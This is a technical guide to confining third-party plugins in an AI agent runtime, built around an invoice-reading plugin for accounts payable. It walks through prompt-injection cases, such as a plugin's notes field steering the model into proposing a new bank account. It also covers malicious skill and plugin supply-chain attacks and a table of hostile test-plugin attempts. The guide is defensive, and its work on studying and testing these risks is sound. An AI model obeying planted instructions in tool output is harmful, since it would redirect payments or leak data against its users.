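Bhat and colleagues tried this with an agent that orders new stock for a supply chain, and inserted format errors into one of its entries. On Kafka, a widely used log system, the agent wrote to the main log, and the errors crashed the program that read it. On Bolt, their own system, the errors stayed on the fork and the program kept running.

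The drawback is that readers of the main log must stop where the fork began, because a promotion could still insert entries after that point. Throughput therefore dipped during each check. An agent that opened such a fork and then did nothing blocked readers indefinitely, so Bhat and colleagues set a time limit, 500 milliseconds in their test, after which Bolt deletes the fork. In the supply-chain test, the agent's own tool created, checked and promoted the fork. If a plugin is untrusted, the kernel should do all three, because a hostile plugin could promote its own bad changes.

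A fork isolates only the log. If the payment program on the fork had a working connection to the bank, the trial run would send real money.

### Effects outside the kernel's database

The kernel cannot undo a bank transfer the way it can undo a ledger transaction that fails halfway. If a payment plugin held the bank credential, it could pay a supplier without making a proposal, bypassing all the checks described so far. The credential therefore belongs with a connector, a trusted component that calls the bank only when the kernel allows it.

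*Runtime Control for AI Agents* distinguishes an approval from an allowance. An approval is a decision by a person or an authorized agent. An allowance is the runtime's permission to act on that approval now. In the paper's example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 alone and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer covers the case.

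The runtime handles this in four steps:

1. It records every input to the approval, including the amount, the rule's version and the approver's authority.
2. When one of these inputs changes, it cancels the allowance and decides again, in this case by sending the claim to a senior reviewer.
3. If the old value later returns, the old allowance stays cancelled, because the change is still in the log.
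4. Just before the payment, the connector confirms that the allowance is still current.

The paper proves that no action goes out without a current allowance if four assumptions hold. Every consequential action must pass through the runtime. Every relevant event must reach the log in time. Nobody may alter the log, the rules or past decisions. No new event may come between the final check and the call. The first is the easiest to break by accident, since one old script with the bank's password can bypass the runtime.

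To illustrate the design, the developers replayed 42 hand-written cases through it and through a version that checks each action only once. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect with the single check and one with the full design. That one was valid when it was sent but became wrong before it finished. The full design also made more work for people, who had to review 14 of 43 proposed actions instead of five. According to the paper, the single-check version is deliberately weak, and simply reapplying the rules before each action would catch many of the same cases.

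A smaller comparison, of five cases with many irrelevant events, is more informative about what to monitor. A version that reacted to every change re-evaluated its decisions 74 times and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily, while the version that tracked only relevant inputs did neither. However, the developers had listed those inputs by hand, and a change to an input missing from the list would leave an outdated allowance in force.

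The connector still needs a way to handle a payment request that the bank doesn't answer. It can repeat the payment safely if the bank accepts an idempotency key, such as a fixed payment reference, but many services don't accept one. In the test environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the 11 write operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and the paper suggests that many real interfaces may do worse. If the software around the model automatically retries an unsafe operation that doesn't accept a key, it duplicates the operation whenever the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost.

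Asking the bank whether the payment went through helps only if the answer is up to date. The same paper found that a status query that did not yet show an operation in progress was worse than no query, because agents trusted it instead of asking a person. Without a key or a reliable query, the connector should record the payment as uncertain and leave it to someone who can call the bank.

### Memory and persona as domain state

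The ledger is obviously domain state and the plugin's cache of scanned pages is not, but an agent's long-term memory is harder to classify. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for its own open-source runtime, which stores what the agent has learned in files that later sessions can search. The runtime keeps the agent's persona (its role, style and lasting constraints) in a file called SOUL.md.

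A user can ignore a bad answer from an ordinary tool. Zhu and colleagues argue that a plugin that writes to memory or persona needs much more trust than one that fetches a web page, because it influences all later behaviour that relies on that data. They propose separate permission levels for plugins that act within one session and plugins that change lasting data. SemaClaw does not have these levels yet. It asks the user before running external tools but trusts its built-in memory and workspace tools to run without asking. They expect this trust to become fragile as outside developers' plugins gain the same access.

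A workable test for domain state is whether anything other than the plugin relies on the data. Memory and persona meet that test, so plugins should only propose changes to them. Suppose the invoice reader could write directly to memory and added the line "Nordlicht Papier has confirmed its new bank account". The kernel's own policy would still require a second person to approve the new account, but the model would read the line in later sessions and might reassure the approver. If the plugin can only propose the line, the kernel can refuse it, or commit it with the plugin's name attached so that a later reader knows where it came from. For changes to the persona, Zhu and colleagues suggest human approval, which is practical because such changes should be rare.

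## Handling what the plugin returns

Even a perfectly confined plugin can do harm through its output. When the kernel sends the invoice reader a scan, the language model reads the returned text before deciding what to request next, and the model usually has permissions that the plugin lacks.

### From a note on an invoice to a new bank account

Suppose the company lets its agent propose changes to suppliers' bank accounts, because clerks sometimes ask for them. The invoice reader has no such capability.

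1. A clerk asks the agent to enter invoice 4812, and the kernel calls the invoice reader.
2. The plugin returns the correct supplier, total and due date. It also returns a `notes` field, which says that the supplier has changed banks and its record needs the new account number. A hostile plugin may have invented the note, or an honest one may have copied it from the PDF.
3. The kernel appends the result to the model's prompt.
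4. The model takes the note as part of the job and requests `bank_account.propose` with the new number.
5. The kernel sees that the request comes from the agent, which has the capability, and accepts the proposal.

The kernel refused this request when the plugin sent it directly. Now the model is making the request on the plugin's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. A second person still has to approve the change, but that person sees the proposal under the agent's name.

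Operating system restrictions don't stop an injection inside a tool's JSON response because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the injection is well-formed data and violates no system-call policy. Logs are not much more help, since according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, they show only a successful, authorized call once a poisoned result has led an agent to leak data.

In this example the note changed which tool the model called. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this control-flow manipulation. In data-flow manipulation, the injected text changes the arguments of a call, such as the account number in a payment the clerk requested. A defence against one kind of manipulation may not stop the other.

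Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. On one benchmark, Anthropic measured an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted each time. The invoice reader handles 200 invoices a day, so a hostile version could make 100 attempts in half a day. The kernel therefore needs defences that work even when the model follows the planted instructions.

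### Descriptions, errors and prompt hooks

Results are only one of the ways in which a plugin's text or files reach something with more authority.

| What the plugin supplies | When something acts on it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Results | After each call | Typed fields instead of free text |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | In every prompt that lists the tool | Wording that the company's staff wrote or approved |
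| Error messages | After a failed call | Fixed codes; the original text goes to the plugin's diagnostic output |
| Text from prompt hooks | Before a model call | A separate, labelled block, or no hook at all |
| Files | When a program on the host opens, indexes or runs them | Inert storage |

Tool descriptions are easy to miss because they affect the model even if it never calls the tool. For instance, the invoice reader's description could include advice on how to treat bank accounts. Parameter names and schema comments also reach the model.

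Error messages require a compromise because the model still needs a description of what went wrong. A code such as `unreadable_date`, with an explanation written by the kernel's developers, gives the model enough information to try again.

A hook that edits prompts gives a plugin the most direct route to the model. OpenClaw's `before_prompt_build` hook runs after the session's messages load, so a plugin can read the conversation and shape what the model sees. According to OpenClaw's *plugins*, operators can block this for a given plugin by setting `allowPromptInjection` to false. OpenClaw also rechecks authority after each hook it waits for and discards stale additions. Both measures are sensible, but native plugins run in OpenClaw's own process and can bypass them.

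When plugins are confined, the kernel can send a hook only the messages the hook needs and put the reply in a separate block labeled with the plugin's name. The kernel should not let the hook change the standing instructions or anyone else's messages. The label helps the kernel track the text, but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in it.

### Typed fields instead of free text

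The `notes` field was the weak point in the example, and the agent didn't need it. To enter a payable, the model needs a supplier, an invoice number, a total, a currency and a due date. The kernel can require a decimal number for the total and a real date for the due date. It can match the supplier against the company's list and pass on the list's spelling of the name instead of the plugin's. It can limit the invoice number to, say, 20 letters and digits. These checks leave the plugin very little room to insert instructions.

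Typed fields stop most control-flow manipulation but not wrong data, which is left to the checks on the proposal.

Some tasks do need the free text. A supplier may write a page explaining why an invoice is overdue, and the clerk may want the agent to act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes using two models for such cases. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model can use the tools but receives only a reference to the text, such as `letter-1`. It can have the quarantined model summarize `letter-1` and the runtime email the summary to the clerk. An injection can still change the email's content, but not its recipient.

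The drawback is that the privileged model cannot reason about text it cannot read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes this objection and has the quarantined model return values of restricted types. For example, the privileged model could receive only a "yes" or "no" on whether the supplier disputes the amount. A hostile letter might still produce the wrong answer, so this approach suits decisions where one wrong answer does limited damage.

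### Labels that follow the data

If untrusted text enters the context, the kernel can at least track it. In information-flow control, every piece of data has labels, and anything computed from it inherits them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the commands an agent runs in a shell. Its integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and its confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Combined data is untrusted if any piece of it is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

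For the accounts-payable agent, this could work out as follows:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice reader's result for invoice 4812 | Untrusted | Accounts staff, auditor, Nordlicht Papier |
| A ledger page with every supplier's balance | Trusted | Accounts staff, auditor |
| The model's context after reading both | Untrusted | Accounts staff, auditor |

If the model's next action is to email Nordlicht Papier, the kernel stops the message, because Nordlicht isn't allowed to read the ledger page. The policy that Kim and colleagues tested blocks data only when the recipient isn't allowed to read it and an attacker may have influenced it. That policy would allow the email if everything in the context were trusted, since no outsider could then have steered the model into sending it.

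Flowsh computes the label of a command's output like this, where ⊔ stands for the combination rule above:

output = model's context ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

Flowsh observes the files and connections while a command runs, so the program doesn't have to report them. A kernel for third-party plugins should add the plugin itself to the formula as an untrusted source. It should also count everything the plugin's process has received since it started, because the plugin may have kept a copy. Otherwise the invoice reader could read one client's ledger and later return parts of it as the contents of a public web page. Flowsh avoids this by running each command in a fresh sandbox.

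The labels are conservative. The kernel would block the email to Nordlicht even if it contained only the word "thanks", because the kernel can't determine which parts of the context the model used.

Runtimes should label data by its origin, not by a model's judgement of what is sensitive. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that relied on the model to detect requests for private data. It leaked 1.9–3.0% of the private items under the attacks it was designed for and 43.8–75.6% under new ones. The paper's own system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the model detects a privacy issue. It kept leaks to 0–3.3% across the tests and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal does use a model to compare a proposed message with the protected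 records, but that model is not given the conversation.

### Less authority after reading untrusted text

An integrity label becomes useful when the kernel ties permissions to it. The idea comes from Biba's 1977 integrity model, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents. When the model reads untrusted data, its integrity drops to the data's level, and it can no longer authorize actions that require a higher one.

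For invoice 4812, the turn starts as trusted because the context holds only the company's instructions and the clerk's request. It becomes untrusted when the plugin's result arrives. The model may still request `payable.propose`, since the kernel checks that proposal anyway, but the kernel refuses `bank_account.propose` or sends it to a person. Zhang's Agent libOS treats this minimum integrity requirement as separate from permission to disclose, so someone who allows the agent to send a confidential file is not also vouching for the text that prompted the request.

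The lower level has to last as long as the text stays in the conversation, so a clerk who enters invoices in the morning couldn't have the agent update a bank account in the afternoon. Starting a new session solves this, as does having a subagent read the invoices and return typed fields to the main agent. However, Anthropic warns that a runtime may trust a subagent's output more than raw tool results because it came from "us". Any free text the subagent returns should keep its untrusted label.

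### Checking where one value came from

A label on the whole context is crude, because one untrusted sentence affects every later request. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks individual values instead. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted input, such as the user's request, sets a rule for each sensitive parameter. The rule for a payee might accept account numbers from the request itself, from an authenticated sender the user named, or from protected fields in the user's own records.

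When the agent later asks to make a payment, ordinary code searches the accepted sources for the account number. A match inside a longer value doesn't count, so `evil.com` fails the check if the trusted text contains only `notevil.com`. No model is involved, so rewording an injection can't change the decision about a given value.

In one test, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, just as it would have blocked a payment to an attacker's account. Invoice 4812 poses the same problem. For a known supplier, the kernel can pay the account on the company's supplier list and ignore the one on the PDF. For a new supplier, somebody has to confirm the account number another way, such as by calling a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

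### Approval screens

All of these defences send some requests to a person, who may not look closely. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. An approval screen should therefore appear rarely and show facts that the plugin could not have written:

```text
Change bank account: Nordlicht Papier GmbH
Current account:     ending 7316 (from the supplier list)
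New account:         ending 3000 (from the invoice reader's
                     result for invoice 4812; no other source)
Requested by:        the agent, during task t-81
```

The kernel takes the current account from the company's data and the origin of the new one from its labels. The approval screen omits the plugin's note. If the approver needs to see the note, or the agent's own explanation, which the note may have influenced, the screen should show it as a quotation. Zhang also limits each permission to release sensitive data to one recipient, one exact piece of content and one use. If the same rule applied to bank accounts, the model couldn't get approval for one account number and submit another.

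### Results from 2026

Three evaluations compare an agent with and without such a defence. Their results cannot be compared with each other because the tasks, models and attacks differ.

| Defence and test | Successful attacks, without and with | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Flowsh: office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, nobody available to approve | 51 of 51; 0 of 40 | 94.1%; 58.8% |
| ROPE: AgentDyn benchmark, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6%; 0.3% | 46.7%; 36.7% |
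| Progent: part of the AgentDojo benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%; 4.2% | 45.2%; 27.1% (both under attack) |

Kim and colleagues used the harshest attacker, one that could dictate the model's output once the planted text had reached it, so the zero they report doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. They ran 17 office tasks and 19 attack cases three times each. With a simulated approver available, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office tasks and asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee. But the simulated approver never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether Flowsh's information helps real people decide.

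The drawbacks were almost entirely limited to tasks that involve outside data. With no one available to give approval, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that used some untrusted data. An invoice reader always handles some untrusted data. Flowsh also made the office tasks take about a quarter longer.

ROPE kept attack success at 0.2–0.3% on AgentDyn with each of four models, and attacks optimized against it did barely any better. Against DRIFT, a defence that compares the agent's actions with an expected plan, optimized attacks raised the success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% on one of those models. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their standard tests on two benchmarks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's message to the user, so there was no tool call to check. In 21, it was in the content sent to a legitimate recipient,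 and in the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by text that an attacker could write.

Filters and specially trained models once looked strong against fixed sets of attacks, but attackers who adapted to them later broke most of twelve published examples more than 90% of the time. Progent instead checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules that a model writes. Most defences of this kind had also been tested only on fixed sets of attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools at LaunchSafe, tried an attack designed to make Progent's model loosen the rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, though they concede that their attack may have been weak. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

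None of these tests included a hostile plugin. Flowsh trusts the tools' descriptions, and ROPE assumes no tools are malicious. The results apply to hostile plugins only if the kernel treats everything from the plugin as untrusted, including fields that would normally identify an authenticated source. For example, if the invoice reader returns `"sender_verified": true`, the kernel can't treat the sender as verified, because the plugin itself wrote that value.

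### Files that other programs open

The invoice reader may also produce files, such as a cleaned-up scan or a table of line items. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026) that trusted tools on the host had acted on files written by sandboxed coding agents.

The kernel should therefore keep plugin files where no program opens them automatically, in a folder outside any project, search index or synchronized drive, under file names that the kernel chooses. Removing execute permission helps but is not enough, because an interpreter or editor extension only needs to read a file to act on it.

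When a file has to leave that folder, the kernel can convert it to a simpler form. A second confined process can redraw the scan as a plain image. A table of line items can go through the same typed checks as any other result, which also handle cells that a spreadsheet program would run as formulas.

Flowsh shows one way to handle plugins that have to change existing files. It holds a command's changes in a separate layer, where other programs on the host can't act on them, and checks them after the command ends. It then applies all of the changes or none, because applying only some might leave the files inconsistent. Its trust labels stay attached to the files, so a later session that opens one of these files still treats the contents as untrusted.

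### Several plugins together

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) warns that skills that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. The same concern applies to plugins. Reviewing each plugin's code and manifest individually can't rule it out, so the kernel also has to check what passes between plugins.

Labels are well suited to this. Suppose the invoice reader returns a supplier's bank details, and the company has also installed a plugin that looks up exchange rates on the web. Each plugin has only the access it needs. If the model includes the bank details in a request to the exchange-rate plugin, the details keep their label, and the kernel blocks their delivery because the plugin's web service isn't a permitted reader. Agent libOS keeps labels on messages between processes so that data can't lose its restrictions by passing through a second process.

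Checking each action also helps when the plugins are benign but the model misuses them. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without added skills on three benchmarks. A guard that checked tool actions before execution reduced safety violations, and the agents kept the skills' benefits on ordinary tasks.

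## Installing, updating and removing plugins

The kernel grants permissions to a particular version of a plugin, such as `invoice-reader` 1.0.0. The grant is justified only if the files on disk are the ones someone at the company reviewed. If the installer fetches different files, or an update replaces them, unreviewed code gets the same access.

### Admitting the invoice reader

Before the plugin runs for the first time, the company and its kernel take seven steps.

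1. **Identify the publisher.** An employee confirms who makes the plugin through a second channel, such as the developer's own website, because anyone can register a similar name on a marketplace.
2. **Fetch an exact version.** The installer downloads version 1.0.0 and fixed versions of the libraries it needs. It runs none of the package's install scripts, which would otherwise execute before any check.
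3. **Verify the bytes.** The kernel computes a SHA-256 hash of the download and compares it with the hash the reviewer noted. If they differ, the installation ends there.
4. **Read the manifest as data.** The kernel can parse a TOML file without running anything in the package. If it had to import the plugin to learn what the plugin needs, the check would come too late.
5. **Show the request.** The operator sees the capabilities in plain words, such as "propose new payables".
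6. **Grant less where possible.** The operator can refuse single lines, as the company did with the model provider's key.
7. **Record the decision.** The kernel writes down what it installed, who approved it and what they refused.

The prompt in kaged's design shows the plugin's name, version, source and requested permissions. It deliberately has no option to install everything at once, but the operator can only approve or decline all the permissions together. An operator who needs an invoice reader will probably approve a network connection the plugin could do without, so a prompt that lets the operator approve only some permissions is safer.

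Plugins with several parts need a longer installation prompt. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill in a Claude Code plugin can invoke a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin. The prompt should therefore list every program in the package and all text the model will read.

The record of the decision could look like this, with the hash shortened:

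```json
{"time": "2026-12-01T09:12:00Z", "event": "plugin.admitted",
 "plugin": "invoice-reader", "version": "1.0.0",
 "sha256": "3b7e...c41d", "by": "m.keller",
 "granted": ["payable.propose", "model.complete"],
 "refused": ["env:OPENAI_API_KEY", "network:api.openai.com:443"]}
```

The kernel should also record a hash of the installed files and check the files against it every time the plugin starts. The sandbox makes the program folder read-only for the plugin, but another program could still change it, or an administrator could by mistake.

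### The pins that four coding agents did not check

Many marketplaces "pin" a plugin to one reviewed version by listing its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact state of the code in Git. According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line tool, later changes to the repository do not affect a pinned plugin.

In September 2026, four coding agents turned out to request a plugin's pinned commit without checking that they had received it, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return other code, and the agent would still report the pinned version. This could happen even if the marketplace had made no mistakes. The attacker might be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen the author's password, or someone who had taken over an abandoned repository. An agent can prevent the attack with a short check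 after the download, comparing the code on disk with the pin and aborting if they differ (Constantin, 2026).

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that did not mention the fix |
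| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved consumer users to another tool in June |

Digital Matters found no entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and no advisory from any of the vendors. A company that relied on the catalogue or on advisories to decide when to update would have missed the flaw.

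AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and its report says that customers of both were unaffected. The report also mentions millions of affected agents, meaning agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. There is strong evidence for the flaw, since OpenAI's changelog describes exactly the missing check.

A kernel that hashes the files it receives doesn't have to rely on Git to return the right commit. If the wrong code still got in, the sandbox would limit it to the invoice reader's permissions. The coding agents had no such limit because, according to AIR, a plugin inherits all the access of the employee who runs the agent.

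### What reviewers and scanners missed

Checking the bytes guarantees that the company runs what somebody reviewed, but the reviewer may have missed something. In June 2026, AIR tested this with its own skill, which promised to design a web page for the user's brand. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR placed it in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement.

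The skill contained no malicious code. It directed the agent to treat a documentation page for the design tool as authoritative, install whatever the page required, and not bother the user with the details. AIR controlled the page and rewrote it after the scans. The new version collected only the user's email address, but it could have collected much more.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the evidence available to outsiders and found the pull request, the review and the skill's file on GitHub. The file was still there on 23 September. The number of agents the skill reached is AIR's own figure, and Hoppe notes that AIR sells security products.

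Criminals have used a similar delay. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that Zenity Labs, another security company's research team, had found on the skills.sh registry. Attackers copied existing skills under nearly identical names, waited until the harmless copies had gathered installs, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but users still had to delete them from their own machines.

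Other malicious skills are harmful from the start and hide it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on a large collection of submitted skills. The sample favours files that somebody thought worth submitting, so it can't be used to estimate how common such skills are on marketplaces. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described look-alike skills that AIR had traced back to July. One was still on skills.sh and had passed three security audits. Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covers a count by Acronis, which also sells security software.

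The numbers in these reports measure very different things:

| Source of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIR, test skill | About 26,000 | Agents that AIR says its harmless skill reached |
| Zenity Labs | More than 1.7 million | Installs of one family of skills, including repeat installs |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | Skills analysed, whether malicious or not |
| Acronis | Over 575 | Malicious skills for OpenClaw |
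| AIR, look-alike skills | 487 | Public repositories carrying the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories |

None of these figures counts infected computers. TechRadar calls the 1.7 million "downloads" in its headline, and Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim. One user may install a skill on several machines or reinstall it after an update, and some installs probably happened while the copies were still harmless.

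An installed text skill does harm only if the model follows it, which models often do in tests. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, by Yang and colleagues, tested 2,826 hostile skill files. According to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), about 96% of the attacks succeeded on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code. An executable plugin can do harm whatever the model does, because its code runs as soon as the runtime starts it.

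Many packages contain both programs and instructions. The look-alike skills from November included a Windows program, and Agent Plugins 1.0, a format that OpenAI, Microsoft and others published in August, puts skills and MCP server settings in one folder. An installer should therefore sort the contents of each package, whatever its label, so that the programs go into the sandbox and a person reads the instructions.

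Even a careful reviewer can approve a link that later becomes harmful. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found skills citing web addresses that their authors had probably meant as dummy examples. Those addresses now lead some visitors to scams, without anyone having to edit the skills. The company can avoid this by copying any documentation a plugin needs into the reviewed package. The invoice reader has no network connection, so it cannot fetch new instructions after the review.

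### When an update needs new consent

An update can make a safe plugin malicious even if the publisher is honest. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes an attack on a plugin that connects OpenClaw to a memory service. Attackers stole the developer's publishing tokens from its release system and used them to publish versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 with a hidden program that steals credentials. Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean.

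The hidden program ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory. It received the gateway's environment variables and, during a recall, the user's prompt. Pinning the plugin to version 0.1.20 would have prevented this, but confirming the publisher's name would not, because the malicious versions came from the real account. In a sandbox with no environment variables and a connection only to the memory service, the program would have found no keys in its environment and could not have contacted the attackers' server. It would still have received the prompts, because the plugin needs them to work.

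The kernel should therefore never update a plugin on its own. kaged's design rules out automatic updates from a registry, and its install prompt shows the differences from the installed version. Suppose the invoice reader's developer releases version 1.1.0 with these changes to the manifest:

```diff
-version = "1.0.0"
+version = "1.1.0"
-env = ["LANG", "OPENAI_API_KEY"]
+env = ["LANG"]
-network = ["api.openai.com:443"]
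+network = ["api.openai.com:443", "rates.example.com:443"]
-processes = 4
+processes = 2
-capabilities = ["payable.propose"]
+capabilities = ["payable.propose", "model.complete", "bank_account.propose"]
```

This comparison could mislead the operator. `model.complete` looks new, but the company granted it separately when it refused the key. The connection to `api.openai.com` looks like something already settled in the plugin's favour, but the company refused it. The kernel should compare the new manifest with what the company granted:

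| Access | Decision for 1.0.0 | Request in 1.1.0 | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payable.propose` | Granted | Same | No |
| `model.complete` | Granted for smudged pages | Now in the manifest | No, for the same purpose |
| OpenAI key | Refused | Dropped | No |
| `api.openai.com` | Refused | Same | No; the refusal stands |
| `rates.example.com` | Never requested | New | Yes |
| `bank_account.propose` | Never requested | New | Yes |
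| Processes | 4 | 2 | No; the kernel lowers the limit |

The operator can accept version 1.1.0 and refuse both new requests. Until somebody decides, version 1.0.0 keeps running.

The kernel should also request approval again if the plugin has a new owner, the package now includes instructions for the model, or data would go to a new recipient under an existing permission. These changes may not appear in the manifest.

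If an update requests no new permissions, the operator doesn't have to reconsider the existing ones, but somebody still has to review the code. For example, version 1.1.0 could misreport totals using only the `payable.propose` permission. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates gives others time to discover a malicious one, though a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting shouldn't wait.

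The kernel should refuse a plugin whose contents have changed without a new version number, because a published version should never change. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden npm plugin and hook install integrity flow* instead adds a warning and a confirmation prompt when a download no longer matches the stored hash. The `--yes` option skips the prompt in automated runs, where nobody is likely to read the warning either.

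### Removing a plugin

Deleting the program's folder leaves a running process, live permissions and unfinished work behind. Suppose the company learns that version 1.1.0 of the invoice reader is malicious. It should remove the plugin in this order:

1. **Block new requests.** The kernel disables the plugin and revokes its capabilities, along with any derived from them. Disabling it also prevents the supervisor from treating the coming stop as a crash and restarting the plugin.
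2. **Stop the process.** kaged first asks a plugin to shut down, waits five seconds by default, and then uses force. That is polite to a plugin that needs to save its cache. A malicious one should get no notice, and the kernel should end every process in its sandbox at once.
3. **Replace exposed credentials.** The company changes every password or key the plugin could have read, at the service that issued it. The invoice reader should have had none, but somebody may have added one while looking for a bug.
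4. **Settle pending work.** The kernel rejects the plugin's uncommitted proposals, cancels its waiting model calls and reopens the tasks for a clerk or another plugin.
5. **Delete private data.** The scratch folder, the cache and the plugin's socket go. If the company wants to investigate, it copies them first to a place where nothing will open them automatically.
6. **Keep the records.** The entries about the plugin's admission, proposals and refusals stay, as does an archived copy of the package that matches the recorded hash.

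If the company is only switching to a better product, the fourth step can be less strict. A proposal for invoice 4812 that is waiting for approval may still be good, so the approver can still decide on it. If it is approved, the kernel checks it against the current ledger as usual and commits it under the old plugin's name.

Linux stores a file's owner as a numeric user ID, so if a new plugin's account reuses a removed plugin's ID, it will own any files that the clean-up missed. The company should not reuse that ID, and should take the removed plugin's name off any allowlist that checks only names.

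Removing the plugin doesn't undo what it has already done. If every record of a proposal includes the plugin's version, the kernel can list all payables that came from version 1.1.0, and the accounts staff can compare them with the scans before the next payment run. The same search finds any lines that the plugin got into the agent's memory.

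## Testing whether the boundary holds

A claim about a sandbox is testable only if it specifies what would count as a failure, which "securely sandboxed" doesn't do. A developer can test, for example, the claim that if the invoice reader tries to open the ledger's database, the operating system refuses and the ledger stays the same. One successful attempt would prove that claim false. Omi pairs each rule for its runtime with the tests that check it, and developers who change the relevant code have to name the rule they affect and update its test.

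### Twelve attempts by a hostile test plugin

The tester needs a plugin that misbehaves on demand. It runs under the invoice reader's manifest, user account and sandbox profile, so it has the same access as the real one.

Prompting a model to attack the system is a less informative test than sending harmful tool calls directly to its checks. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) tried both on OpenParallax, an open-source personal agent. Three models refused every harmful request whether or not the protections were on, so those runs did not test the protections. Fokou then sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the agent's checks, which blocked 277 under the default settings. Earlier testing had exposed gaps in the policy, which Fokou closed before the final run, so the score is weak evidence of how the checks would handle attacks outside the suite.

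A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Each test run should therefore include a legitimate proposal for invoice 4812 that the kernel has to accept, because otherwise a kernel that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Before the run, the tester copies the whole system and plants values that exist nowhere else, such as a fake API key in the runtime's environment and a marked file in another plugin's folder. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) uses such canary tokens to get unambiguous results, since the fake key can appear in the test plugin's output only if it leaked.

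| Target | Attempt | Expected response | Evidence to check | Fault if the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, by file | Append an approval of `p-5520` to the log | "Permission denied" or "no such file" | The log contains no such approval and its hash chain verifies | The plugin's profile or account gives access to the log |
| Records, by output | Print a fake approval with line breaks to standard error | The kernel stores it only as quoted plugin output | No `proposal.approved` event | The kernel copies plugin text without escaping it |
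| Model calls, direct | Connect to a test server standing in for the provider | The connection fails | The server's own log shows no connection | The sandbox has an open network route |
| Model calls, budget | Send two requests that fit the budget separately but not together | The second waits or fails | Spent and reserved tokens never exceed the limit | The kernel checks the balance without reserving |
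| Domain state, direct | Insert a payable into the ledger's database | The operating system blocks the file or socket | The ledger's contents are unchanged | The plugin can reach the database |
| Domain state, by request | Send `bank_account.propose` | `capability_denied` | The log has the refusal and the account is unchanged | The kernel checks the form of a request but not the permission |
| Inherited credentials | List environment variables and open files, and search for the fake key | Three harmless variables; standard input, output and error | The fake key is absent from the output | The runtime passes on its environment or open files |
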